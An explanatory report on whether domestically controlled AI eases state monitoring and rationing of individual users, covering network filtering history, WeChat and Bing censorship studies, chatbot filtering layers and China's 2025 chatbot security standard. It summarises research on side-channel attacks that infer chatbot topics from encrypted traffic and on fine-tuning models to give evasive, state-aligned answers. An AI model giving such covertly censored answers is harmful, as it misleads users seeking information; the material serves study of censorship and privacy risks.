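# Does domestically controlled AI make it easier for states to monitor individual users and ration their access?

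## What domestic control of AI means and what is in dispute

Sovereign AI is AI whose models, data, computing or operation a government tries to keep under national control. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) traces the term's popularity largely to the chip designer Nvidia, whose chief executive told a Paris conference in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. Governments from Europe to Southeast Asia and Latin America now pay for such systems. They mostly give economic or security reasons, or want AI that works well in local languages.

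National control of AI may also make it easier for a government to see what a named person asks an AI service, alter the answers that person gets, or grant and withdraw their access. Monitoring or restriction aimed at one identifiable person, rather than everyone in a country, is called user-level control. People disagree about whether sovereign AI makes it easier, partly because they mean different things by "sovereign".

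An AI service depends on a stack of layers: chips and energy at the bottom, then data centres, then models, and on top the application people use. No country owns the whole AI stack, and most could not afford to. Taiwanese companies make about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML has 90 per cent of the market for the lithography machines that chipmakers need, according to *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, a Just Security article by researchers from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political rights and internet freedom. Singh and Sengupta, in *Sovereign AI* (2025), therefore treat sovereignty as a matter of degree, spread over data, computing, models and norms. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), a commentary from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, separates "harder" versions of sovereignty,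 in which every component is domestic, from "softer" ones, in which a government keeps some leverage over suppliers it still depends on.

### Four meanings of "domestic"

In the simplest sense, domestic control of AI means that local investors or the state own the provider. It can also mean that the servers are in the country, whoever owns them. A model can also be domestic because people in the country trained it, as Thailand's science and technology agency did with a Thai-language model called Pathumma. Finally, domestic control can mean that the government can compel a service's operator, because the company needs a local licence, employs local staff or keeps assets within reach of the courts.

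A data centre is often in one country while its operator or technology comes from another. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but those made up 48 per cent of the investment. Operators from the host country accounted for only 11 per cent. The figures are rough, because the team could identify no operator for 36 per cent of the investment, but they show that foreign companies often run domestic data centres. Malaysia hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres, and Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, points out that this exposes machines on Malaysian soil to American and Chinese law. In France, by contrast, a French joint venture called Bleu runs a cloud on Microsoft's technology.

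A government's ability to read and restrict a user's questions depends most on whether it can compel the service's operator. The operator normally handles the user's text and account, and can switch the account off, so a government that can give it orders needs little else. Local ownership and hosting matter indirectly, because local owners have more to lose by disobeying and police can enter a local building. But a local server is of limited use to police if only people abroad can administer it or hold the keys to its data. Singh and Sengupta make the related point that laws requiring local storage do not by themselves stop foreign companies from accessing and managing the data. Training a model domestically shapes its answers, usually for every user alike, but gives the government no information about who asked.

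A domestic provider is a company or public body that its users' government can compel directly. A foreign provider runs its service from outside the users' country and answers first to another government.

### The path of a question

Suppose the police have arrested a woman's cousin at a protest, and she asks a chatbot which lawyers take such cases. The question is plain text on her phone, so anyone who controls the phone, through spyware or by seizing it, can read it. The app then encrypts the question and sends it to the provider through her telecom operator, which knows whose line it is. The provider's server decrypts the question and matches it to an account, which may include an email address, phone number, payment card or checked identity document.

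An input filter may stop the question at that point. If the question passes, the model either answers it or, because of its training, refuses openly or changes the subject. An output filter can still block the answer before it reaches her screen. The provider may then store the whole exchange in a log linked to her account.

Most of the tools for monitoring and limiting individual users are already in ordinary commercial use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of the big American providers and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had account identification with request tracing, output filtering, regional limits and per-caller limits in production. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and retention on Google's standard tier extends to 90 days. Ansari's ratings record only that the technology exists, and the tools work only if the operator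 cooperates. A government that wants user-level control therefore needs little new technology, but it does need to get an operator to use these tools on its behalf.

The log of users' requests is the part a provider can most easily do without. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes zero data retention, under which the provider discards a customer's text as soon as it has processed it. Without a log, a government can still demand that the provider start monitoring someone, but it cannot review what that person asked last month.

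### What encryption in transit hides

Encryption in transit, usually with Transport Layer Security (TLS), protects the question between the phone and the provider's server. The telecom operator carries scrambled text, but it can normally tell which service the woman is using because her phone sends the server's name in readable form as it opens the connection. In *RFC 9849*, which became a proposed internet standard in March 2026, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues describe Encrypted Client Hello, a way to encrypt the name as well. They caution that it is not enough alone, since the phone's address lookup and the server's numerical address may still reveal the service. The operator can therefore block the service for everyone or cut off her line, but it cannot block only her question about lawyers.

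Encrypted chatbot traffic still reveals something about its content. Chatbots send their answers in small pieces as the model produces them, and the size and timing of the encrypted pieces vary with what the model is writing. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, recorded such traffic from 28 models and trained software to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated ones. They projected that, with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the target topic, the software could flag between 5 and 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the models. Some providers have since added countermeasures, but each of the three defences they tested reduced the leak without eliminating it.

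Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to with 76.7 per cent accuracy, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing. Their software only had to choose among broad categories, such as summarisation and code generation, and every prompt fell into one of the six, which would not be true of real traffic. Neither team recovered the wording of a question, although Pouryousef and colleagues cite other work that reconstructed parts of conversations. A telecom operator that had chosen a topic beforehand and collected training examples might draw up a list of suspects this way, but it would have much more trouble finding out what any of them had asked.

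Chatbot providers can often read their users' conversations. An encrypted messaging company carries text that it cannot read. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) explains that a chatbot provider is often itself one end of the conversation, so encrypting the connection does not keep the text from the company or from police with a valid legal demand. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a partial exception, because it runs queries on Apple's servers without making the data broadly available to Apple. OpenAI has a long-term plan to encrypt chats so that no one else, not "even OpenAI", could read them, which implies that the company can read them now.

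### Five ways to ask the same question

If the woman uses a foreign service that her government has not blocked, the government can learn on its own only that her connection reached a chatbot at a certain time. To read the conversation, it has to approach the provider or get into her phone.

She might instead use a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts her traffic again and sends it through a server elsewhere. Her telecom operator then sees a connection to the VPN. The VPN company can tell which service she is using but cannot read her question. The chatbot provider still reads everything and knows her by her account. How well the VPN protects her depends on who runs it, and Iran has state-backed ones. Using a VPN can also draw attention. Vesteinsson (2026) reports in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, Freedom House's latest survey, that many mainstream Russian services were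 checking their users for signs of VPN traffic.

A foreign company may also agree to follow local law. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) describes two such agreements by Starlink, the American satellite internet company. Officials in Kazakhstan said that it had agreed to comply with the country's information and communications laws, which the authorities have used to restrict access and monitor users. Officials in India said that it would store local users' data inside the country. Starlink carries traffic and does not run a chatbot, so its agreements are comparable to those an AI company might make, but the user data it could read is not. China and Vietnam require chatbots from both foreign and domestic firms to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive topics. How closely a foreign service that follows local rules resembles a domestic one depends on the terms, because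 a company can agree to filter its answers and still keep its logs abroad.

With a licensed domestic service, the government can order one company to identify the woman, hand over her questions, change her answers or close her account, and the order does not have to go through a foreign head office. China also has real-name registration, which ties accounts or phone numbers to a verified legal identity, so where it applies the provider does not have to guess who she is.

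Her last option is an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. If she runs it on her own computer, her question never leaves the machine, so no provider would learn that she had asked it. A model trained to avoid politics would still avoid it, though further training can remove such refusals.

| Set-up | Who can read the question | Who can name the asker | Who can change the answer |
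|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign service, not blocked | The foreign provider | The provider, if the account carries real details; the telecom operator can name the subscriber but lacks the text | The foreign provider |
| Foreign service through a VPN | The foreign provider | The provider, if the account carries real details; the telecom operator can name the subscriber as a VPN user | The foreign provider |
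| Foreign company that complies with local law | The provider, and the user's government if the terms give it access | The provider, and the government on the same terms | The provider, including on the government's orders |
| Licensed domestic service | The provider, and the government by direct order | The provider and the government, most surely under real-name registration | The provider, including on the government's orders |
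| Model on the user's own computer | Anyone with access to the computer | Anyone with access to the computer | The model's developer, in advance and for all users; the user, by retraining it |

### The positions

The Freedom House researchers argue in Just Security that government investment in AI "may enable censorship and surveillance, particularly in authoritarian states". Models built under government oversight may absorb local censorship law. The researchers expect this in Thailand, where the law forbids criticism of the monarchy, and in Vietnam, which imprisons people for what they post. New computing capacity may also make surveillance more effective. They cite the United Arab Emirates, whose leading AI company, G42, has drawn scrutiny in Washington for apparent ties to surveillance and spyware firms. They also argue that a domestic system makes it easier to do without the global internet.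 A scientist on Iran's national AI platform said its designers meant it to work even if the country were entirely disconnected.

This third strand builds on an older worry. Freedom House's *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom’s Decline* (2023) suggested that foreign chatbots might indirectly give people in closed countries access to uncensored information, and reported that China, Russia and Vietnam were already moving to block that access.

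The argument about censorship has some direct evidence. The researchers cite a November 2025 experiment by Gazzetta, a media research lab, in which the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had more information about labour organising in China than ChatGPT or Gemini did, and suppressed more of it. The argument about surveillance is weaker on user-level control. Its examples, such as Chinese police using face recognition to track protests, concern AI as a tool for watching people, and none involves a government reading what someone typed into a chatbot. The researchers also accept that states have a legitimate interest in where sensitive government data goes. They ask for human rights assessments and limits on data collection, and do not oppose sovereign AI as such.

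Others emphasise law and leverage. Richardson and colleagues argue that a government's legal claim over a data centre becomes actual control only through enforcement power, company cooperation and international agreements. On this view, a company's nationality is a rough proxy for control, which a government can acquire by other means. Russia, for example, tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018 and failed. By 2022, according to Freedom House, new blocking technology and laws that forced popular platforms to comply had given the government much greater practical control, even though it did not own the platforms. An obvious objection is that a foreign company can refuse to comply and give up the market, an option that a domestic company lacks.

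Supporters of sovereign AI worry about a different threat, which is dependence on foreign governments and companies. American law can oblige American companies to hand over data wherever they store it, and China has comparable laws. People in other countries who use American or Chinese chatbots are therefore exposed to a government they cannot vote for. Supporters also fear being cut off by export controls, a commercial decision or a "kill switch". Meinhardt and colleagues give some grounds for this fear. American export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and OpenAI itself chose to shelve a large computing project in Britain. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios describing the remedy as AI "within your borders, under your control". Kratsios was recommending American products for this purpose, but Meinhardt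 and colleagues find that such products often change how a country depends on American companies without ending the dependence.

The critics and the supporters of domestic control can both be right. Bleu and similar French ventures aim to put data beyond the reach of American demands by having a French company operate the service under European law, but this also exposes the operator to French demands. Whether a user benefits depends on which government that user has more reason to fear and on what its courts allow, so the answer may be quite different for a French hospital and an Iranian student.

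The useful comparison is therefore between what a government could see, alter or withdraw if a person in its country used a domestic provider and what it could if the same person used a foreign one. Comparing a Chinese user of DeepSeek with an American user of ChatGPT does not isolate the effect of domestic control, because both use domestic services and live under very different governments. Spyware on the phone and the telecom operator's view of the line largely don't affect the comparison, since they are much the same with either provider. The difference depends on which foreign service the person would otherwise have. It is probably large if that service is unblocked and its operator ignores the local government, and it may be close to nothing if the foreign company filters, stores and discloses as local law requires.

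## How finely states could filter the internet before chatbots

Filtering granularity is the size of the smallest thing a censor can block without blocking anything else. That may be a whole service, one page, one post, or one person's access to a post. Before chatbots, granularity depended mainly on where the filtering happened. A government could order its telecom operators to block any foreign site without the site owner's help, but the blocking was usually coarse. Finer filtering had to happen inside the service, so the owner had to take part.

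### What a telecom operator can block

A phone opens a web page in several steps, and an operator can interfere at each of them. The phone first asks a directory, the domain name system (DNS), for the site's numerical address, and the operator can return a false one. Iranian networks did this in March 2020, according to *Iran temporarily blocks the Farsi language edition of Wikipedia* (2020) by the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), which collects censorship measurements from volunteers. On six networks, people who looked up the Farsi edition, fa.wikipedia.org, got an address that Iran commonly uses for its block page. People could not reliably avoid this by using Google's or Cloudflare's directories outside Iran, because the same false address came back.

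An operator using the directory can't block anything smaller than a site name. In Iran, a block on Persian Wikipedia's name cut off every article under it, whatever the subject. English Wikipedia stayed open, and so did the mobile version of the Persian edition, which has a slightly different name.

The operator can also drop all traffic to a numerical address. This works even if the user already knows the address, but many unrelated sites may share it, and a service that rents cloud servers can quickly move to another. Russia ran into both problems in April 2018, when its communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, ordered operators to block the messaging app Telegram for refusing to give the security service its encryption keys. Telegram moved to addresses belonging to Amazon and Google. Roskomnadzor blocked those too, well over ten million at the peak, and disrupted unrelated online businesses.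 The app kept working for most of its Russian users, and Russia lifted the ban in 2020.

A more precise method is to read the server's name as the encrypted connection opens. OONI documented this in Iran. When testers connected to Wikipedia's true address, the connection broke as soon as they sent the opening message. They got through when they put the name of a different Wikimedia server in that message and asked for Persian Wikipedia only inside the encrypted part. When they sent the name of Persian Wikinews to an unrelated server, that connection broke too, so the filter was evidently reacting to the name alone. Blocking by server name spares other sites at the same address but still blocks everything under that name. Encrypted Client Hello, the new standard for hiding the name, would push operators back towards the cruder methods.

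Reading the server's name is a simple form of deep packet inspection, in which network equipment examines what traffic contains as well as where it is going. On an unencrypted connection, the equipment can read each page's full web address and text, which encryption would hide, so an operator can block one article and allow another.

Not every operator has the equipment or uses it. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) cites a study of India in which several internet companies blocked thousands of sites on official orders, but only one, Jio, filtered by server name. The same order could therefore have different side effects depending on a person's internet provider.

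Iran used page-level inspection heavily while it could. For *Citation Filtered* (2013), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Brooklyn College requested every page of Persian Wikipedia from computers inside Iran. The requests went to the researchers' own server, so a failure meant that the filter had blocked the page, not that Wikipedia was down. They found that 963 of more than 317,000 articles were blocked, or about 0.3 per cent. Of the blocked articles, 403 concerned civil and political subjects, including 129 about the disputed 2009 election and its aftermath. More than half of the blocked articles were biographies.

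Iran's censors had listed most of the blocked articles by their exact web addresses. They blocked another 92 with a list of 28 keywords. This keyword filter mistakenly blocked the articles on the Mediterranean island of Gozo, the Cameroonian footballer Emmanuel Kundi and the Iranian village of Kaskan, apparently because their addresses contained strings of letters that also occur in sexual or profane words.

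### Encryption and the all-or-nothing choice

In June 2015 Wikipedia began delivering every page over HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between the reader and the site. Network operators could still tell that someone was reading Persian Wikipedia, but not which article. This made Iran's list of forbidden articles largely ineffective, and OONI notes that Iranians could then easily open the censored pages. The government had to either block the whole edition or allow all of it. It mostly allowed it, and the block of March 2020 lasted about a day.

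Clark, Faris and Heacock Jones (2017) looked for the effect worldwide in *Analyzing Accessibility of Wikipedia Projects Around the World*. They checked what users in 15 countries could reach and examined Wikipedia's traffic records, which covered requests for 1.7 million articles from late 2011 to April 2016, according to the technology news site Silicon UK. They found less censorship of Wikipedia in June 2016 than before the switch. China was probably blocking the Chinese edition, and Thailand and Uzbekistan were probably interfering with particular editions from time to time.

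That is decent evidence that encryption helped readers, but it does not isolate encryption's effect. Clark told Harvard Magazine that the change had several causes, and the team could not explain many of the suspicious events in its data. The comparison also stops in 2016, and some governments later blocked the whole site. Turkey blocked all of Wikipedia in April 2017 over entries that said the country sponsored terrorist organisations. The block cut off 290,000 Turkish-language entries, according to a Harvard Law School account of its researchers' work on internet censorship. China has blocked every language edition since April 2019.

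Governments treated other encrypted platforms the same way. In early 2016, according to Harvard Law School, Malaysia blocked the publishing site Medium because the company would not delete reporting on a government corruption case. Egypt blocked Medium the following year, although hardly any of its articles were about Egyptian politics. Zittrain, Faris and colleagues (2017) tested 2,046 websites in 45 countries for *The Shifting Landscape of Global Internet Censorship* and concluded that the spread of encryption and the move of content onto large platforms had together led to broader crackdowns in some cases.

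Whether a state blocks a service seems to depend a good deal on what the country would lose. China blocked GitHub, an American site where programmers store and share code, in January 2013. GitHub was already encrypted, so the network could not block individual pages without blocking the whole site. Chinese developers protested publicly, among them Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China, and access returned within days.

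Material that a government dislikes can be hard to block when it is stored on a service people use for many other things. *The Uncertain Effects of HTTPS Adoption on Access to Information Worldwide* (Meisenzahl and Tilton, 2018) gives an example from Egypt, which blocked the website of Human Rights Watch in September 2017, a day after the organisation published a report on torture by the security forces. Egyptians shared a copy stored on Google Drive. To block that copy at the network level, Egypt would have had to block Google Drive for everyone.

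As encryption spread quickly, states more often had to choose between blocking a whole site and leaving all of it open. Meisenzahl and Tilton checked about 2,000 popular or politically relevant sites and found that the share available only over encrypted connections rose from 40 per cent in June 2017 to 58 per cent a year later. An operator can slow a service down instead of blocking it, which users may mistake for a bad connection, but this still affects everyone who uses the service.

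### Filtering inside the service

A company that filters its own service does not face this choice, because it can read what its users send and knows which account sent it. On WeChat, the Chinese messaging app owned by Tencent, each message passes through a Tencent server, which can check it for forbidden words before delivering it.

For *One App, Two Systems* (2016), researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab registered two WeChat accounts with mainland Chinese phone numbers, one with a Canadian number and one with an American number. They sent 26,821 keywords that they had extracted from the blocklists of other apps used in China. In group chats, WeChat blocked 174 of these keywords when a Chinese account sent them. In one-to-one chats it blocked only two, both ways of writing Falun Gong, the name of a banned spiritual movement, and two months later it let both through. Citizen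 Lab suggests that Tencent, WeChat's owner, watched group chats more closely because a message there could reach up to 500 people.

The rules could be quite specific, since nearly half of the 174 were combinations of words. A user could write about 4 June (the date of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre), students or democracy movements separately, but a message that mentioned all three vanished without notice to the sender or recipients.

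WeChat applied these rules based on the phone number a user had first registered with. The clearest evidence comes from the app's built-in web browser, which Citizen Lab used to try the million most popular websites with a Chinese account in China, a Chinese account on an American network, and a Canadian account on an American network. WeChat blocked 41 sites for the Chinese account on both networks but let the Canadian account open them. Most were gambling sites, and about a fifth were news and media sites. A student in Toronto who had registered with a Chinese number could therefore be blocked from sites that her Canadian flatmate could open in WeChat over the same internet connection.

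Filtering continued after the student linked the account to a foreign number. Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) found that accounts first registered in mainland China were still under Chinese terms four years later. Citizen Lab could not tell whether Tencent had designed the system this way to keep control of citizens abroad or had bundled censorship with other features for Chinese users, such as mobile payment. A network filter in China could not have had this effect on someone in Canada.

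Tencent was still filtering by category of account, and the tests did not measure whether it treated individual mainland users differently. Research on Chinese blogs and forums provides better evidence of filtering by individual.

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, and checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. From about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, they drew a random sample of 127,283 for closer analysis. The sites removed about 13 per cent of posts overall. In the three cases they monitored almost continuously, most removals came within 24 hours. Censors worked largely by hand, and a single site might employ up to 1,000 of them.

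The team identified 87 bursts of discussion and traced each one to an event. When the event was a protest, or could otherwise bring people together outside the government's control, the share of posts removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. During bursts about government policy or other news, it was slightly lower than usual. Censors deleted posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it. They also deleted posts about a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province.

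The 2011 study could not detect posts that a site stopped before publication. To address this, King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 sites, randomly assigning whether each post concerned a collective-action event and whether it favoured the government. Automatic filters held back 40 per cent of the submissions for review, and 63 per cent of those never appeared. Writing about a collective-action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, while criticising the government had no clear effect.

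These results rest on four collective-action events in the spring and early summer of 2013, and they provide little evidence about self-censorship or arrests. They may also not apply to later years or other kinds of service. Chinese search engines, for instance, restrict many searches about the country's leaders that are unrelated to protests. The two studies do establish that Chinese platforms, across hundreds of sites at once, could remove one post and leave up a similar one, which no network filter could have done on an encrypted foreign blog.

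King and colleagues also set up a Chinese forum, closed to the public, to find out what tools such sites had. The standard software let a site's manager hold posts for review based on their wording or on the user's internet address, earlier posts or last login. The manager could also bar an account from posting, reading or both. Any small forum in China could have these user-level controls by 2013, but the team concluded from the suppliers' advice and their own tests that most sites with automatic review relied on keywords.

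Some platforms combined filtering with monitoring. Zhang and Sastry report that when a message on the Chinese video network YY contained a listed word, the app sent the message and the identities of its sender and receiver to a remote server. A network operator could not have compiled such a record from encrypted traffic.

### Bing against Baidu

The comparison so far favours the view that domestic companies make fine filtering possible, but it is between Chinese companies that cooperate and foreign ones that mostly do not. A fairer test needs a foreign company that has accepted Chinese rules, such as Microsoft. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) compared Microsoft's Bing, then the only major foreign search engine still available in China, with its Chinese rivals.

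An empty page from a search engine may mean that the search was censored or that nothing matched. To tell the difference, Citizen Lab wrote searches that would return results unless they were censored. On Bing, it searched for pages containing either the word "microsoft" or the phrase being tested. If nothing came back, the phrase had triggered a filter. To detect partial censorship, in which a search engine shows results only from approved sources, the team limited the search to Microsoft's own website, which was unlikely to be on an approved list. A program then shortened the phrase until it found exactly which words were responsible, and repeated the test over several hours. The team tested Bing through a VPN in China and the other platforms from Toronto.

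The first experiment used the names of 18,863 people with Wikipedia articles. Bing restricted searches for 189 of them, Baidu, its main Chinese competitor, for 219, and Sogou, another Chinese search engine, for 282. The second experiment used a database of 505,903 terms from the blocklists of other Chinese products and turned up 60,774 censorship rules across seven platforms. Baidu had more of these rules than Bing.

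The number of rules a search engine has is a misleading measure of how much it censors. Baidu had 559 rules for partial censorship that included the character for Xi, the surname of China's president. Bing had only one, but it restricted every search containing the character, including searches for an actress called Xi Xue. Citizen Lab therefore measured each rule's effect by estimating how many web pages contained the words in it. By that measure, Bing censored slightly less than Baidu overall because Baidu restricted more material about sex, illicit goods and crime, but Bing censored more material about politics and religion.

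Similarly, for the restricted names the researchers compared, Bing took its approved sources from a single list of 92 websites, most of them state-approved news outlets. Baidu used roughly two lists, one of 70 sites and the other of 301.

The result calls for some caution, because the number of pages containing a word is only a rough guide to what people search for, and the breakdown by subject rests on samples of 200 rules per platform. Microsoft told Fox News at the time that it had not yet been able to analyse the findings fully. But the result does not seem to be limited to one product. In 2024 Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, reported further Citizen Lab research in which Bing's translation service in China censored more than Baidu's and Tencent's.

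It is less clear why a foreign company would censor more than its Chinese rivals. Chinese law holds companies responsible for what appears on their platforms, punishes failures with fines or the loss of a licence, and leaves companies largely to write their own blocklists. A company unsure what is banned has good reason to block more than it must, and a foreign company may be less sure than Baidu and have invested less in precise filtering. A Chinese company may also lose more users by censoring too much. King and colleagues found a similar pattern among Chinese sites in 2013, when private sites, which wanted more posts and readers, held back fewer submissions than government-run ones did.

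The Bing result is strong evidence that foreign ownership doesn't guarantee a freer service. But Bing's filtering was broad and crude, and the government got more selective blocking from Baidu, the domestic company.

Microsoft was not the only foreign company to cooperate. Citizen Lab mentions LINE, a Japanese company's chat app that filtered keywords for accounts with mainland Chinese phone numbers, and a version of Skype for the Chinese market that silently blocked messages and logged them. At the time, Twitter withheld posts from users in a particular country when it accepted a request from that country's government, so a state could have a foreign company hide a single post from its population.

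Foreign companies can still refuse a government's demands, as Medium did in Malaysia, so governments can rely more on domestic companies such as Tencent or Baidu than on foreign ones such as Twitter. This difference shrinks once the foreign companies that refuse are gone. In China, the remaining foreign search engine, run by an American company, had agreed to filter, and its users got no more political information than users of Chinese search engines.

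## How AI services filter questions and answers

A chatbot provider can check everything its users write, as Tencent does on WeChat, and it also controls the reply. It can refuse, change the subject, give the government's position, or leave one fact out of an otherwise good answer. Outsiders find this filtering hard to measure. Researchers could count the posts that disappeared from Chinese websites, but only the person who asked sees a refusal, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*.

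### Where a provider can change an answer

When the woman asks which lawyers take protest cases, the answer she gets depends first on training data, the text from which a model learns. If censors removed most articles about such lawyers years ago, a model trained on what was left may not be able to name any. Nobody has to order the model to omit them, and the same gaps can affect foreign models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) cites research in which even Western models avoided topics that China prohibits when the question was in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, but not when it was in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

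*AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a similar result from a study in *Nature*. When researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China is not generally considered one. When they asked in Chinese, it replied that the answer depends on how you define democracy. The researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots, though they expect some to try.

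After the main training, developers fine-tune a model in a shorter round of training on examples of the answers they want. This can take very few examples. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning problems and 30 questions about Taiwan paired with evasive, official-sounding answers. The model then evaded 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed. It also became more evasive about other Chinese subjects that the 30 examples had not mentioned, which suggests that this kind of fine-tuning is not very precise.

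The provider can also add written instructions before each question, normally hidden from the user. It might instruct the model to recommend only state legal-aid offices, either for every user or for one account.

The input and output filters are separate from the model. Some are keyword lists, and others are classifiers, smaller models that sort text into categories such as violence or hate speech. ChatGPT appears to use both a trained model and a filter of this kind. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages and ran the same pages through the filter that OpenAI offers to developers. The filter flagged 5.2 per cent of the pages on subjects that are sensitive in China, while GPT-5 itself refused 0.4 per cent. Across all subjects, the filter's most common reason was violence, which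 suggests that a filter with no political purpose can still remove political history.

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the provider decides which sites they can use. A chatbot limited to approved sites, as some of Bing's results in China were, would summarise state media even if the model itself were unrestricted.

| Layer | How quickly a provider can change it | Can it differ by user? | Does it travel with downloaded weights? |
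|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months, usually with a new model | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Only if the provider runs several versions | Yes |
| Written instructions | Minutes to hours | Yes | No |
| Input and output classifiers | Hours to adjust, longer to retrain | Yes | No |
| Keyword lists | Minutes to hours | Yes | No |
| Retrieved sources | Hours | Yes | No |

The provider can vary instructions, filters and source lists by user because it applies them to each request separately, when it already knows which account sent it. The table also suggests that a government that can compel the provider can act faster and target individual users. State media and past censorship may shape a foreign model's training data without the developer's cooperation, but this works slowly and affects everyone who uses the model. To block answers about a protest on the day it happens,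 or to treat one account differently, a government needs the provider to act.

Providers change their restrictions quickly and without announcing it. Dai and colleagues, who repeated their test every two weeks, found that GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent in the second half of August 2025. OpenAI's other systems showed no such rise. The researchers could only guess why GPT-4.1's rate had changed.

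The form of a refusal gives some clue to its source. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. They took error messages and identical stock replies as signs of a separate filter, and freshly worded refusals as signs of fine-tuning. DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned errors. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's filter replaced answers to some political questions in Chinese with the message "Content Exists Risk". Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, used stock replies, and refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites covered the topic and gave a link to Yandex's search page.

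Restrictions from fine-tuning stay in a model when someone downloads it. Naseh and colleagues found this in DeepSeek's R1. They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 evaded and that three American models treated as harmless. In 97 per cent of cases, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes out and produced a standard passage favourable to China instead of openly refusing. The team selected only questions that R1 evaded, so this collection can't show how often it does so. A second test gives a better indication. The team wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 evaded every question on 66 of those subjects.

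Related models behaved differently. V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, evaded about 13 per cent of the 10,030 questions. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output evaded fewer than 1 per cent. A copy of a model's weights therefore keeps its restrictions, but a new model trained on that model's answers to other questions may not acquire them.

### China's national standard

The most detailed public rules for these layers are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended, not mandatory, but it supports a process that Chinese law requires. Chatbots that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they open to the public. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large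 language models originating from China*, report that 238 services completed this process in 2024. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

The standard lists 31 risks in training data and answers. The first group of eight includes inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and undermining social stability, along with terrorism and pornography. The others range from age discrimination to leaking trade secrets. Much of this would not be unusual in another country's rules.

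Filtering begins with the training data. A provider must check a sample from each source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy".

An appendix to the standard describes a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, which the provider updates at least once a week. The library should contain at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These category minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider decides what most of the library covers. The appendix is marked "for reference", so its numbers are guidance for assessors and companies, while the rules in the main text are requirements.

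The same appendix describes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly and covering all 31 risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and under clause 5.2 at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be free of every listed risk. The standard defines these answers as the model's original output, before any other processing. If assessors apply that definition as written, a provider cannot pass by putting a strict filter in front of an unrestricted model and has to train the restrictions into the model itself. Anyone who later downloads the weights then gets the restrictions too.

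The standard also limits how often a chatbot may refuse to answer. Providers build one bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must answer. The second bank must include questions about China's system, history and "heroic martyrs". In a sample of 300 questions from each bank, the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the first and no more than 5 per cent of the second. A chatbot that refused every political question should therefore fail.

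Clause 6.5 requires providers to detect prohibited input from individual users through keywords, classifiers or other means. Providers must also set and publish a rule for taking measures, such as suspending service, when a user enters such material many times in a row or a certain number of times in one day. Providers choose that number, and the clause does not mention reporting users to the authorities. They must also have enough staff to monitor a service of that size.

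Clause 6.7 covers models that run on a phone or other device. The user has to activate the service through an official channel. A security module on the device checks the model's output against keyword libraries and keeps safety logs, and the provider updates the keywords whenever the device is online. The module must support uploading the logs over the network or exporting them from the device. The provider therefore keeps some control over a commercial Chinese model even when it runs on a user's phone, but model weights that someone downloads and runs independently do not come with these controls.

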